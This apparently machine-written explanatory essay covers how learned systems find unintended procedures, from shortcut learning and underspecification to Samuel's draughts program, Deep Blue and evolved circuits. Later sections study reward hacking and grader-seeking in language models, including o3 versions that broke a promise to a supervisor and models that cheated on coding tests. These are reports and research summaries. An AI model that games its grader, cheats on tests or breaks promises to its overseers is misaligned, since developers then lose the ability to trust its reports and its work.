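# How machine solutions to human tasks differ from human solutions, and why learned systems surprise their designers

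## The same answer by different procedures

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer programs to do things people do by thinking or perceiving. Early programs mostly followed rules that programmers wrote by hand. Most current ones are learned systems, whose behaviour comes from adjusting a large set of numbers to fit data or raise a score. People and learned systems now do many of the same tasks, such as playing board games, forecasting illness from patient records, recognising objects in pictures, doing arithmetic and proving theorems. They often give the same answers but may reach them in different ways.

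A procedure is the series of steps a person or machine takes to get from an input to an answer. Two procedures can give the same answers on every case anyone has tried and different answers on the next one. People constantly guess at procedures without noticing. A teacher who watches a pupil add three-digit numbers correctly expects her to manage four digits too, because he assumes something about how she adds. The same assumption about a learned system can be badly wrong, and its designers may be as surprised as anyone because they did not write the procedure.

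### Task, procedure and machine

The usual vocabulary for this comes from the study of vision. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that an information-processing device needs explaining at three levels, using a supermarket cash register as his example.

The top level is the computational level, which covers what the register computes and why. The register adds because addition matches what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing costs nothing. The total doesn't depend on the order of the goods, or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately. Returning an item cancels its price. Only addition meets all these conditions. The next level is representation and algorithm, which covers how the device writes numbers and what steps it takes with them. Thirty-seven can be written as 37, XXXVII or,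 in the binary notation of computers, 100101, and a method that suits one notation may be hopeless in another. The bottom level is the hardware. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be following the same algorithm as the register, with neurons in place of transistors. Two engineers even ran the standard unbeatable method for tic-tac-toe on a computer built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set.

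Marr's three levels are the task (which outputs are right), the procedure (how the device gets to them) and the machine. He held that the levels constrain each other only loosely, and that a device's mistakes are a good guide to its procedure, since "different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways." He had applied this test to two programs he wrote with Tomaso Poggio, both of which matched the images from the left and right eyes. Experiments on human perception gave evidence against the earlier program as an account of the brain and favoured the later one.

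### Is it a multiple of 3?

Take the task of deciding whether a whole number is a multiple of 3, and the number 471. Long division works from the left: 4 leaves 1, then 17 leaves 2, then 21 leaves nothing, so the answer is yes. Or one can add the digits, 4 + 7 + 1 = 12, and check that 12 is a multiple of 3. The trick works because 10 is 9 + 1 and 100 is 99 + 1, so that

$$471 = (4 \times 99 + 7 \times 9) + (4 + 7 + 1).$$

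Everything in the left-hand bracket is a multiple of 3, so the whole number is divisible by 3 exactly when its digit sum is. The same argument works for a number of any length. Long division and the digit sum therefore agree on every whole number, although long division has to take the digits in order and the digit sum can take them in any order or all at once. The digit sum test also depends on the notation. In binary, six is written 110, and its digits add up to 2, which is not a multiple of 3.

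There are stranger ways to do it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of integers based on residue classes via modern deep learning algorithms*, fitted a sum of waves to 150 example numbers and arrived, after rounding, at

$$r = 1 - 0.577\,\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi n}{3}\right) - \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi n}{3}\right).$$

For any whole number *n*, the formula gives *r*, the remainder when *n* is divided by 3, which is 0, 1 or 2. The researchers had supplied waves of the right length, so the fitting only had to find the coefficients. Schoolchildren check for multiples of 3 with long division or the digit sum rather than trigonometry. All three methods are *equivalent procedures*, which always give the same answer but differ in speed and in what they require of the machine.

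Suppose a learner sees only a sample, in which 3, 6, 9, 33, 36 and 39 are labeled "yes" and 4, 5, 7, 8, 14 and 25 are labeled "no". The rule "contains only the digits 3, 6 and 9" fits all of these examples but fails on 12. It misses 21 of the 30 two-digit multiples of 3 and 273 of the 300 three-digit ones, though every number it labels "yes" is a multiple of 3. This rule is a *shortcut*, a procedure that gives right answers on the training cases by using a cue that fails elsewhere.

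Testing on new cases can miss a shortcut if the new cases resemble the old ones. The digit rule would have passed if the tester had gone on to 63, 69 and 17. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* by training a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer indicated the category, because it had learned to use position and ignore appearance. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller. Shape was the intended rule, but nothing in the training pictures favoured it over position or pixel count.

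A different sort of failure comes from the score. Suppose that training adds a point whenever the system answers "yes", whatever the number. The best policy is then to answer "yes" every time, which earns full marks on all whole numbers but is right on only a third of them. Researchers call this *specification gaming*, which means scoring well on the stated measure without doing what its designers meant. More examples can correct a shortcut, as adding 12 to the sample rules out the digit rule, but they would not help here because the system earns points whether or not it is right.

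### How a network comes by its procedure

Most of these learned systems are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Numbers that encode the input (digits, pixels, words) enter a layer of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes the total on, typically after turning negative totals into zero. The next layer does the same with those outputs, and so on until the last layer produces an answer. Large networks have billions of weights. The weights start out random, so the network's answers are useless at first.

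Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, describes the standard way of improving them. Training needs a loss function, which measures how far the network's output is from the correct one. Say the network gives a probability of 0.40 that 12 is a multiple of 3. The right answer is yes, and a common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the right answer, here about 0.92. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for every weight at once, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight *w* a small step in the direction that lowers the loss *L*:

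$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where *η* sets the size of the step. Afterwards the network might give 12 a probability of 0.45, for a loss of 0.80. Training repeats this over a great many examples.

The correct answers can come from several places. For photographs, people often write the labels. For a language model, the label is the word or piece of a word that the model has to predict, so it comes from the text itself. Games are harder because a win or loss comes only after many moves. One solution is to train the network to predict how promising a position is, using its own later estimates as targets for earlier ones. In each case, the designers choose the architecture (how many units there are and how they are connected), the data and the training objective, which is the quantity that training pushes up or down, but they don't choose the procedure. The loss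 depends only on the answer, so digit sums and remainders appear nowhere in the training loop.

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that, of the three levels, people understand the top one best because they define the training objective explicitly, while the algorithms underneath are "not pre-defined". The objective can affect results in unexpected ways. When researchers asked GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, probably because 30 appears more often in written text. Someone counting one by one would find 29 no harder than 30, so the errors suggest that GPT-4 used a procedure other than plain counting.

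In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, Poggio (2012) proposed adding learning as a level above computation, because someone who knows how to train a machine to recognise objects can reproduce the ability without understanding the algorithm the machine uses. He thought full understanding still required every level. Marr himself had complained of older AI programs that often the only way to find out whether one would handle a given case was to run it, which is now the normal situation in the field.

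Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, argues that the levels can be separated cleanly in digital computers but not in brains, and that learning from large datasets fits none of them well. He has a point about neural networks, where the same weights are both the method and what carries it out. But even someone who doubts the three-level scheme can accept that different procedures can produce the same outputs, as his own example of the many algorithms for sorting a list shows.

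Training also does not reliably find a simple procedure when one exists. When Wu and colleagues trained networks to take the decimal digits of a number and output its remainder on division by 3, accuracy stayed near chance, at about 0.33. When the researchers included the remainder of the digit sum in the input, every network's accuracy exceeded 0.9. The networks were small by today's standards, so the result doesn't show what larger ones can do, but it does show that performance can depend heavily on how designers present the data.

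### Many procedures fit the same data

The twelve-number sample above has another flaw. The rules "the first digit is 3, 6 or 9" and "the last digit is 3, 6 or 9" also fit it perfectly. The three rules about digits give different answers for 13 and 31, but neither number is in the sample, so something other than the data determines which rule a learner ends up with.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) made this problem widely recognized in the field. Training is *underspecified* when it could return many different systems that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind. The paper's simplest example is the standard model of an epidemic, in which early infections grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is the transmission rate and *D* is how many days a person stays infectious. Early case counts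 determine only that difference. For illustration, *β* = 0.3 with *D* = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does *β* = 0.7 with *D* = 2. The early curves are indistinguishable, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and under 5% at the peak of the second.

They then looked for the same thing in working systems. They trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the photograph collection ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training. The copies performed almost equally well on ordinary test photographs, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its score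 on the altered ones.

Most of that drop, about 56 points, occurred in all fifty copies, so it reflects a weakness they share. Underspecification accounts for the differences between them. If misleading data were the only cause, identically trained networks should all fail in the same way.

In language models, however, scale may reduce the variation between seeds, at least in ordinary output. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of models that differed only in seed. The predictions became more alike early in training, then moved sharply apart, then slowly converged again. Larger models came back together faster, and the smallest never did. But two models can make the same predictions by different procedures, and finding out whether they do requires examining their internal computations.

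### Looking inside

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied a task that resembles following cups in a shell game. The model reads a series of shuffles of, say, five objects and has to give their final order. A person would probably move the objects in their head, one shuffle at a time.

Researchers can check what a network does instead with a *probe*, a small model trained to read a given piece of information from the network's internal activity. Any reordering of objects amounts to either an odd or an even number of two-object swaps. Li and colleagues kept the language model fixed, recorded its activity at each layer, and trained a simple classifier to tell odd from even using that activity. They then tested the classifier on sequences it had not seen. If it succeeds, the information is present in the activity, but the model does not necessarily use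 it.

To show that a model uses information in its internal activity, researchers need a *causal intervention*, in which they change that activity and see whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. Li and colleagues used a version called activation patching. They ran the model on one sequence, then on a copy with a different first shuffle, so that the two runs gave different answers. During the second run, they overwrote part of the activity with numbers saved from the first. If the output shifts back to the first run's answer, the overwritten part carried information the answer depended on. They scored the shift from 0 (no effect) to 1 (fully restored).

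Li and colleagues found that each further layer roughly doubled the number of shuffles a model had worked through. If the model had shuffled step by step, each layer would have added only one. The researchers found no evidence of step-by-step simulation. Instead, the models merged neighbouring shuffles into single combined ones, then merged those, so that eight shuffles take three rounds of merging. Some models did only this. Others first worked out whether the combined shuffle was odd or even, which cuts the 120 possible orders of five objects to 60, and then used merging to settle the rest. Which procedure a model learned was largely a matter of chance and sometimes made a large difference on long sequences. An extra training task beforehand could steer a model towards either one.

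A difference in location alone is weaker evidence. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes copies of a small language model, trained on identical text from different random starting weights, that learned to tell apart the senses of ambiguous words at a similar pace. The components that mattered most were in different layers from copy to copy. The paper interprets this as a sign of different mechanisms, and it may be, but the copies could also be using the same procedure in different layers.

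Psychologists cannot alter a person's thoughts midway through a sum, so they infer human procedures from errors, reaction times and what people report. For decades, they treated orderly, rule-like behaviour as evidence that people follow rules internally. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that this inference has weakened now that neural networks show much of the same behaviour. The rules may describe the task correctly even if people carry it out by a process more like a neural network. People who have learned the digit-sum trick can report using it and write out the steps, but how people recognise a face or judge a chess position is partly unknown.

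## Programs that surprised their authors, from 1843 to reward-trained agents

The idea that a machine cannot surprise its designer is older than any working computer. In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that he never finished. Ada Lovelace translated an article about it and, in her own *Notes by the Translator* (1843), warned readers not to exaggerate the engine's powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could "do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

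An essay in The American Scholar points out that this sentence means both that the engine can do *only* what we know how to order and that it can do *everything* we know how to order. Lovelace's last note gives an example, a list of steps for calculating the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in many mathematical formulas. She knew all the steps, and the engine would have supplied numbers that were tedious to work out by hand.

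Turing (1950) answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, writing, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He admitted that this was mostly because he calculated too hastily what they would do. He anticipated the objection that such surprises reflect on him and not on the machine, and replied that philosophers and mathematicians are prone to the mistake of assuming that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact. Turing also proposed building a simple program and teaching it as one teaches a child. He expected the teacher to often know very little about what was happening inside it, but thought the teacher might still predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent.

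### Samuel's draughts program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, built a program of this sort for draughts (checkers in America). It chose moves by tree search, which means working through possible moves and replies before choosing a move. A full search to the end of the game would have taken far too long, so the program stopped after a few moves and scored the positions it had reached with a formula:

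$$V = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n$$

Each *f* is a feature of the position, such as how many more pieces one side has or how freely its pieces can move, and each *w* is the weight given to that feature. The program then picked the move that led to the best score, assuming the opponent would choose the replies that lowered that score most.

The program learned in two ways. The simpler was to store positions along with the scores it had computed for them by searching. If a later search looked three moves ahead and ended at a stored position whose score came from looking three moves further, the program got the benefit of a six-move search while searching only three moves.

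The other way was to adjust the weights. For any position, the program could compare the formula's immediate score with the score it got by searching ahead, which is usually more reliable because it accounts for later moves. If the formula gave 4 and the search gave 7, the formula had undervalued the position, so the program shifted weight towards the features that counted in the position's favour. One copy of the program adjusted its weights while playing against another copy whose weights stayed fixed. This was an early form of self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself.

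In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that his program learned, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better than he did. He had given it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete, partly redundant list of features that he thought might matter. He didn't know how much each feature should count, or even whether it was good or bad to have.

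### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

A year later the program was at the centre of a dispute. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, used it to attack the belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He granted that people could probably understand any machine's behaviour eventually, but he worried that a fast machine might finish its task long before anyone worked out what it did, when criticism would be useless. Learning makes the problem worse, because when a program sets its own weights, its designer lacks a working understanding of many of the steps it takes.

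The delay matters most when the goal is slightly wrong. A bottle factory that runs for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it. A machine that learned strategy from war games might sacrifice the country to win on points, if the rules for victory differed from what the country wanted. Wiener compared these cases to "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He wrote that we had better be sure the machine's purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". His examples are early descriptions of specification gaming, in which the machines do harm without having a will of their own.

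Samuel replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the central passage, in which he insists that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He says that, apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of a machine that was not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or are derived from them by rules the programmer wrote. He argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

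Samuel's own program is good evidence for his view. He chose the features, the search, the rule for changing weights and the standard of success. Given the starting weights and a record of the games, a clerk could compute every later weight by hand and end up with the same player, and nobody would call the clerk's written calculations original.

But the clerk would need a very long time, and Samuel could not do the clerk's work before playing. Samuel was writing about where a program's aims come from, while Wiener's concern was whether a designer can foresee what the program will do in time to step in. A program can have no aims of its own and still be unpredictable in practice. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener later asked whether any creator can play a significant game with his own creature. Samuel lost at draughts to the program he wrote, which suggests that a creator can.

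Samuel (1981) still disagreed with Wiener in comments drafted for the editor P. R. Masani, calling his later worries "almost paranoid" and his fears "largely unjustified". He also complained that people who followed Wiener were blaming the computer for human failings. But he approved of an earlier paper in which Wiener had described the machine's dangers as those of human stupidity in material form. A badly chosen purpose is also a human failing, so both sides could claim to have been right, and they disagreed less about the bottle factory than their tone suggests.

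The word "surprise" covers two different experiences. In the first, a programmer understands the procedure completely but doesn't know the answer, because it was too laborious to work out in advance. Someone who writes a program to find the 10,000th prime number, for example, will probably not expect 104,729. Turing's surprises were mostly of this kind, and so were Samuel's weights. In the second, someone knows exactly what answer they want, but the program reaches it by a kind of solution they had never considered, as Go professionals found in 2016. Checking the arithmetic more patiently does little to prevent this second kind, because designers don't check for things that haven't occurred to them. Samuel's program could produce few surprises of this kind, since it could only reweight features that he had listed.

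### A circuit that evolved on one chip

In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex set out to produce an electronic circuit without designing it. For *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997), he used a field-programmable gate array, a chip of small logic cells whose functions and connections the user sets by loading a string of bits. He used one corner of the chip, a square of 10 by 10 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure.

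The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by settling its output at one voltage for the first and a different voltage for the second. This is easy for an engineer with a clock, a component that ticks at a steady rate, because the circuit can count ticks during each wave, but Thompson provided no clock. The cells respond within a few billionths of a second, while one wave of the faster tone lasts a ten-thousandth of a second, so the circuit had to measure times tens of thousands of times longer than its cells took to respond.

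He used a genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding. It began with a population of random bit strings. The computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played both tones and scored how well the output separated them. It then spliced together pairs of high-scoring strings, flipped a few bits at random and tested the offspring in the same way. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* describes how each round moved the population slightly closer to the target. Like gradient descent, the method adjusts numbers to raise a score, regardless of how the result works. After a few thousand generations, the circuit could tell the tones apart.

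Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit was using by holding cells at a constant value and checking whether it still worked. Fewer than 40 of the 100 mattered. A few of those had no chain of connections to the output, yet the circuit got worse when he fixed their values. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) makes the same point about parts that looked unnecessary to a human but proved essential. The unconnected cells must have affected their neighbours other than through the wires, perhaps through the shared power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

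The circuit also depended on the piece of silicon where it had evolved. When Thompson loaded the same bits onto a different part of the chip, the circuit performed worse until it evolved further there. Cells with the same design differ slightly in their physical properties, and engineers avoid relying on these differences by treating every cell as a perfect switch. Thompson's scoring didn't discourage such reliance, because it tested each circuit in one place on one chip. The circuit had found a shortcut, as described in the previous section, with the physical properties of one patch of silicon as the cue.

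Marr's division between procedure and machine also fails for Thompson's circuit. A description of the circuit as a network of ideal switches would leave out cells that it needs, whereas one can describe how the cash register adds without mentioning its transistors.

### Three cases from digital evolution

Thompson's experiment belongs to digital evolution, the field of breeding programs, circuits and simulated creatures. Researchers in the field had traded stories like his for years, and Joel Lehman and many colleagues collected them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). They checked the facts, but a collection of anecdotes can't show how often such surprises happen. Researchers usually fix the bug, rerun the experiment and leave the surprise out of the paper, so the published stories could be a small or unusually colourful share of the total.

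In the early 1990s Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could move over land. He scored them on their average speed over a short trial and hoped for legs or a snake-like wriggle. Instead he got tall, stiff towers that fell over, some with a somersault at the end. The score rewarded falling because it is fast and a tall body falls a long way. Sims dealt with this by letting each creature settle before the timing began.

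Students on a university course wrote programs to play five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on a board with no edges. One evolved program won many games by making moves extremely far away. Opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a loss. The weakness was in how those programs stored the board, which nobody had thought of as part of the game, rather than in the rules or the scoring.

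A team that included Antoine Cully and Jeff Clune wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage, so it evolved gaits for every combination of how much each foot touched the ground. One combination required all six feet to stay off the ground all the time, which the researchers wrongly assumed was impossible. The search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This gait was what the team had asked for, and it did not depend on a flaw in the score or the simulator.

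### The boat race

Reinforcement learning trains a system, usually called an agent, on a numerical reward for what it does. Training makes actions that lead to more reward more likely. A *policy* is the agent's way of choosing actions, and training aims for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t r_t\right]$$

where *π* stands for a policy and *r<sub>t</sub>* is the reward at step *t*. Anything the designers want that does not change some *r<sub>t</sub>* has no effect on which policy wins.

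OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that researchers trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. People who play it try to finish quickly, ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would go with a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle, repeatedly knocking over three targets, and it timed each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it crashed into other boats, caught fire and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

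A table with invented numbers shows why. Each target is worth 10 points, the race lasts at most 96 seconds, and a lap of the lagoon takes 8 seconds.

| Policy | Targets hit | Score | Finishes the race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head straight for the finish | 10 | 100 | Yes |
| Race, hitting targets on the way | 30 | 300 | Yes |
| Circle the lagoon for 12 laps | 36 | 360 | No |

A person reads the last column first, but training uses only the score, and circling has the highest score in the table.

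A bonus for finishing could put the proper race ahead, but to set it high enough, the designer must already know about the lagoon and how long a boat can stay there. Any bonus above 60 points is enough under the original time limit. If someone doubles the limit, a boat can complete 24 laps in the lagoon and score 720 points, so the bonus has to exceed 420.

There is a more principled repair. The targets are a *shaping reward*, a series of small payments on the way to the real goal, and Google DeepMind (2020) notes that such payments can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". That means giving every position a value Φ, here the distance covered along the course, and paying only for changes in it:

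$$r = \Phi(\text{new position}) - \Phi(\text{old position})$$

A boat that goes round in a circle gains as much as it loses, however many laps it does. If the agent discounts later rewards, the formula needs a matching discount. The method works well for a boat race, where progress is easy to define. It helps much less when the goal is an honest report or useful software, because nobody has a formula for Φ.

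OpenAI suggested that an agent could instead imitate human players, receive ratings from people on its behaviour, or infer from many similar games that the goal of a race is to finish. OpenAI conceded that an inferred reward might be wrong too.

### Are these just bugs?

One can fairly call the boat race an ordinary bug, and Samuel could have said the same about the bottle factory. The researchers rewarded the agent for hitting targets, and it hit them. On this view, the boat race shows nothing about learned systems in particular, since any program with the wrong instructions does the wrong thing, and the remedy is to write better instructions.

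The diagnosis is right for CoastRunners, but it comes after the fact. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) helps explain why. Laidlaw describes reward hacking as involving a stand-in for the true goal that works within some range of behaviour, but outside that range, pursuing it makes a system do worse at the true goal. Among people who are trying to race, those who hit more targets probably tend to race better, so someone who checked the score against any number of ordinary players could have concluded that it was a good measure. The agent's search led it to the lagoon, where a high score no longer went with good racing. Laidlaw proposes keeping the system close to a reference behaviour while it pursues the reward, which limits the damage without anyone having to find every such failure in advance.

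An agent can also fail when its reward is correct. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. The coin was at the right-hand end of its training levels, so running right collected it every time. The reward did not determine which procedure the agent would learn, for the same reason that the twelve-number sample in the previous section did not determine the rule for multiples of 3.

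### Following the grader

Companies now also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The model writes a program or solves a problem, an automated grader scores the result, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A model can score well by doing what its developers intended. It can also work out what the grader rewards and produce that, a tendency Højmark and colleagues call *reward-seeking*. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, both approaches give identical outputs, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

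The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, separated them by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They invented a world in which the grader prefers one style of code and some other party prefers the opposite style. The other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, European Union law. The styles were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. A language model then wrote about 4,600 documents on each party's preferences, in the form of memos, news articles, papers and so on. The team trained one copy of the model under study on these documents, and a second copy on a set with the preferences swapped. Finally it gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared the style of the code:

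$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

*R* is the share of programs written in style *f*. In the first term, the grader *G* prefers *f* and the other party *D* prefers the alternative. In the second term, *D* prefers *f* and *G* prefers the alternative. The gap is 1 for a model that always follows the grader, −1 for one that always follows the other party, and 0 for one that ignores both.

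The design guards against two simpler explanations. The documents describe what each party likes but never how AI systems behave, so the model has no behaviour to copy. The parties also always disagree. In early trials that gave only one party's preference, models tended to infer that everyone else shared it, so a model that used the grader's style might have been trying to please the user.

As a check, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. The method identified all three correctly on short programming tasks. On three other sets of tasks it did less well with the user-pleasing version, which leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attributed this to that version's weak training. Their explanation is plausible, but the result leaves some doubt about the method.

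They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved from early to late in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew during training, whichever party it was compared with. The gaps between other pairs of parties changed comparatively little. Those gaps should have grown too if later versions had merely become better at absorbing documents. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

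The most striking test concerned honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then faced a task it could complete only by breaking that promise. In one world the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and in the other these preferences were reversed.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
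|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's preference multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finishing, but it had done so about as often before it saw any documents, so this reading did not make it less honest. Reading that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its word most of the time, even though the leadership in that world wanted the task done. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

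Training that rewards cheating strengthens the tendency to favour the grader. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, supplied a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the gap was 15 points in the version that had learned to cheat and 2 in the original. None of the documents mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so the change seems broader than a habit of using them.

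These results come from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and every measurement used a copy of the model that the documents had altered. They don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. They answer part of the bug objection, because even when a grader scores every training case as its authors wished, the trained model can still follow the grader. Correcting the grader's mistakes would remove one reason the two procedures diverge, but it wouldn't determine which one the model learns.

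### Cheating in current models

Measured rates of cheating depend on how cheating is defined and detected. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. The institute did not prompt any model to cheat. Another language model reads each attempt and flags violations. Because it may miss some, the institute treats its rates as lower bounds.

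Højmark and colleagues collect evidence on models more recent than o3. In June 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. Even when neither the prompt nor the written reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned grading, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Such awareness is not cheating, but a count based only on visible reasoning and actions would miss it.

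## Why a task is redefined once a machine performs it: chess to mathematical proof

Samuel lost at draughts to a program he had written and still saw nothing in it beyond his own instructions. Chess seemed a more serious test. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the early chess programs, argued in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor." In 1957 Simon had forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*.

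In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. By then some people who had once treated chess as a test of intellect no longer did. A *redefinition* of a task is a change in what people think the task requires, or what performing it shows, after a machine has performed it. Researchers also call this the AI effect. People sometimes redefine a task because they were wrong about which procedures could perform it, although the change can sound like an excuse.

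### What chess seemed to require

Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) described two kinds of program. One examines every line of play to a fixed depth, and the other follows only the lines that look promising. Both use minimax, a rule that assumes the opponent will choose the most damaging reply. Samuel's program later used it too. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program was of the second kind. It proposed moves that served goals such as keeping the king safe or controlling the centre, much as a chess teacher might.

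People play selectively. In work published in the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players of different strengths to think aloud while they chose a move. Grandmasters considered better moves than good club players did, but not many more of them, and they did not look much further ahead. De Groot also showed players an unfamiliar position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it. Masters got nearly all of it right, and weaker players much less. When William Chase and Herbert Simon tried this in 1973 with pieces scattered at random, the masters' advantage largely disappeared. Their advantage had come from a memory for familiar arrangements, built up over years of play.

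In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would ever beat every human player. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might decline a game because it would rather talk about poetry.

### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue used tree search, as Samuel's program had, but on a scale no person could match. It looked six or more steps ahead from every legal move, according to a profile of Hofstadter excerpted in The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013). It scored the resulting positions with an evaluation function, a formula like Samuel's. Most of its chess knowledge came from people. Slides that Deep Blue's designers prepared for the engineering conference Hot Chips show that they set out to include every evaluation term in the chess books, along with terms for known weaknesses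 of computer players.

The difficulty is the number of positions. A typical position allows about 35 legal moves, and a half-move is one player's turn, so looking six half-moves ahead leads to

$$35^6 = 1{,}838{,}265{,}625$$

end positions, or about 1.8 billion. Each further half-move multiplies the number by 35.

*Alpha-beta pruning* avoids most of this work without changing the result. Suppose the program has established that move A leaves it slightly ahead whatever the opponent does. It then considers move B, and the first reply it examines captures the program's queen. It can skip the other 34 replies, because this one already makes B worse than A. Full search and pruned search give the same value for the best move, so they are equivalent procedures, like long division and the digit sum.

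How much pruning saves depends on the order in which the program examines moves. In the best case it always tries the strongest move first. To be sure of a position's value, it then has to establish two facts. One is that it can get at least that much, which means fixing one good move at each of its own three turns and checking all 35 replies at each of the opponent's three. That takes 35 × 35 × 35 = 42,875 end positions. The other is that the opponent can hold it to no more, which takes another 42,875 with the roles reversed. One line of play belongs to both sets, so the total is

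$$35^3 + 35^3 - 1 = 85{,}749.$$

This is about 21,000 times fewer than the full search. Perfect ordering lets a program look almost twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation. No program orders moves perfectly, since knowing the strongest move in advance would make the search unnecessary. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) lists refinements that bring programs closer, such as storing results for positions that recur, reordering moves and searching some lines further than others.

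Deep Blue combined this with speed. It used 480 custom chess chips (Hsu, 1999, *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*) and searched about 200 million positions a second on average. Schaeffer puts Kasparov's rate at two positions a second. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, had wanted to see what would happen if someone made a strong chess machine a thousand times faster. A thousandfold speed-up lets a machine search just under two half-moves deeper with full search, or nearly four with ideal pruning.

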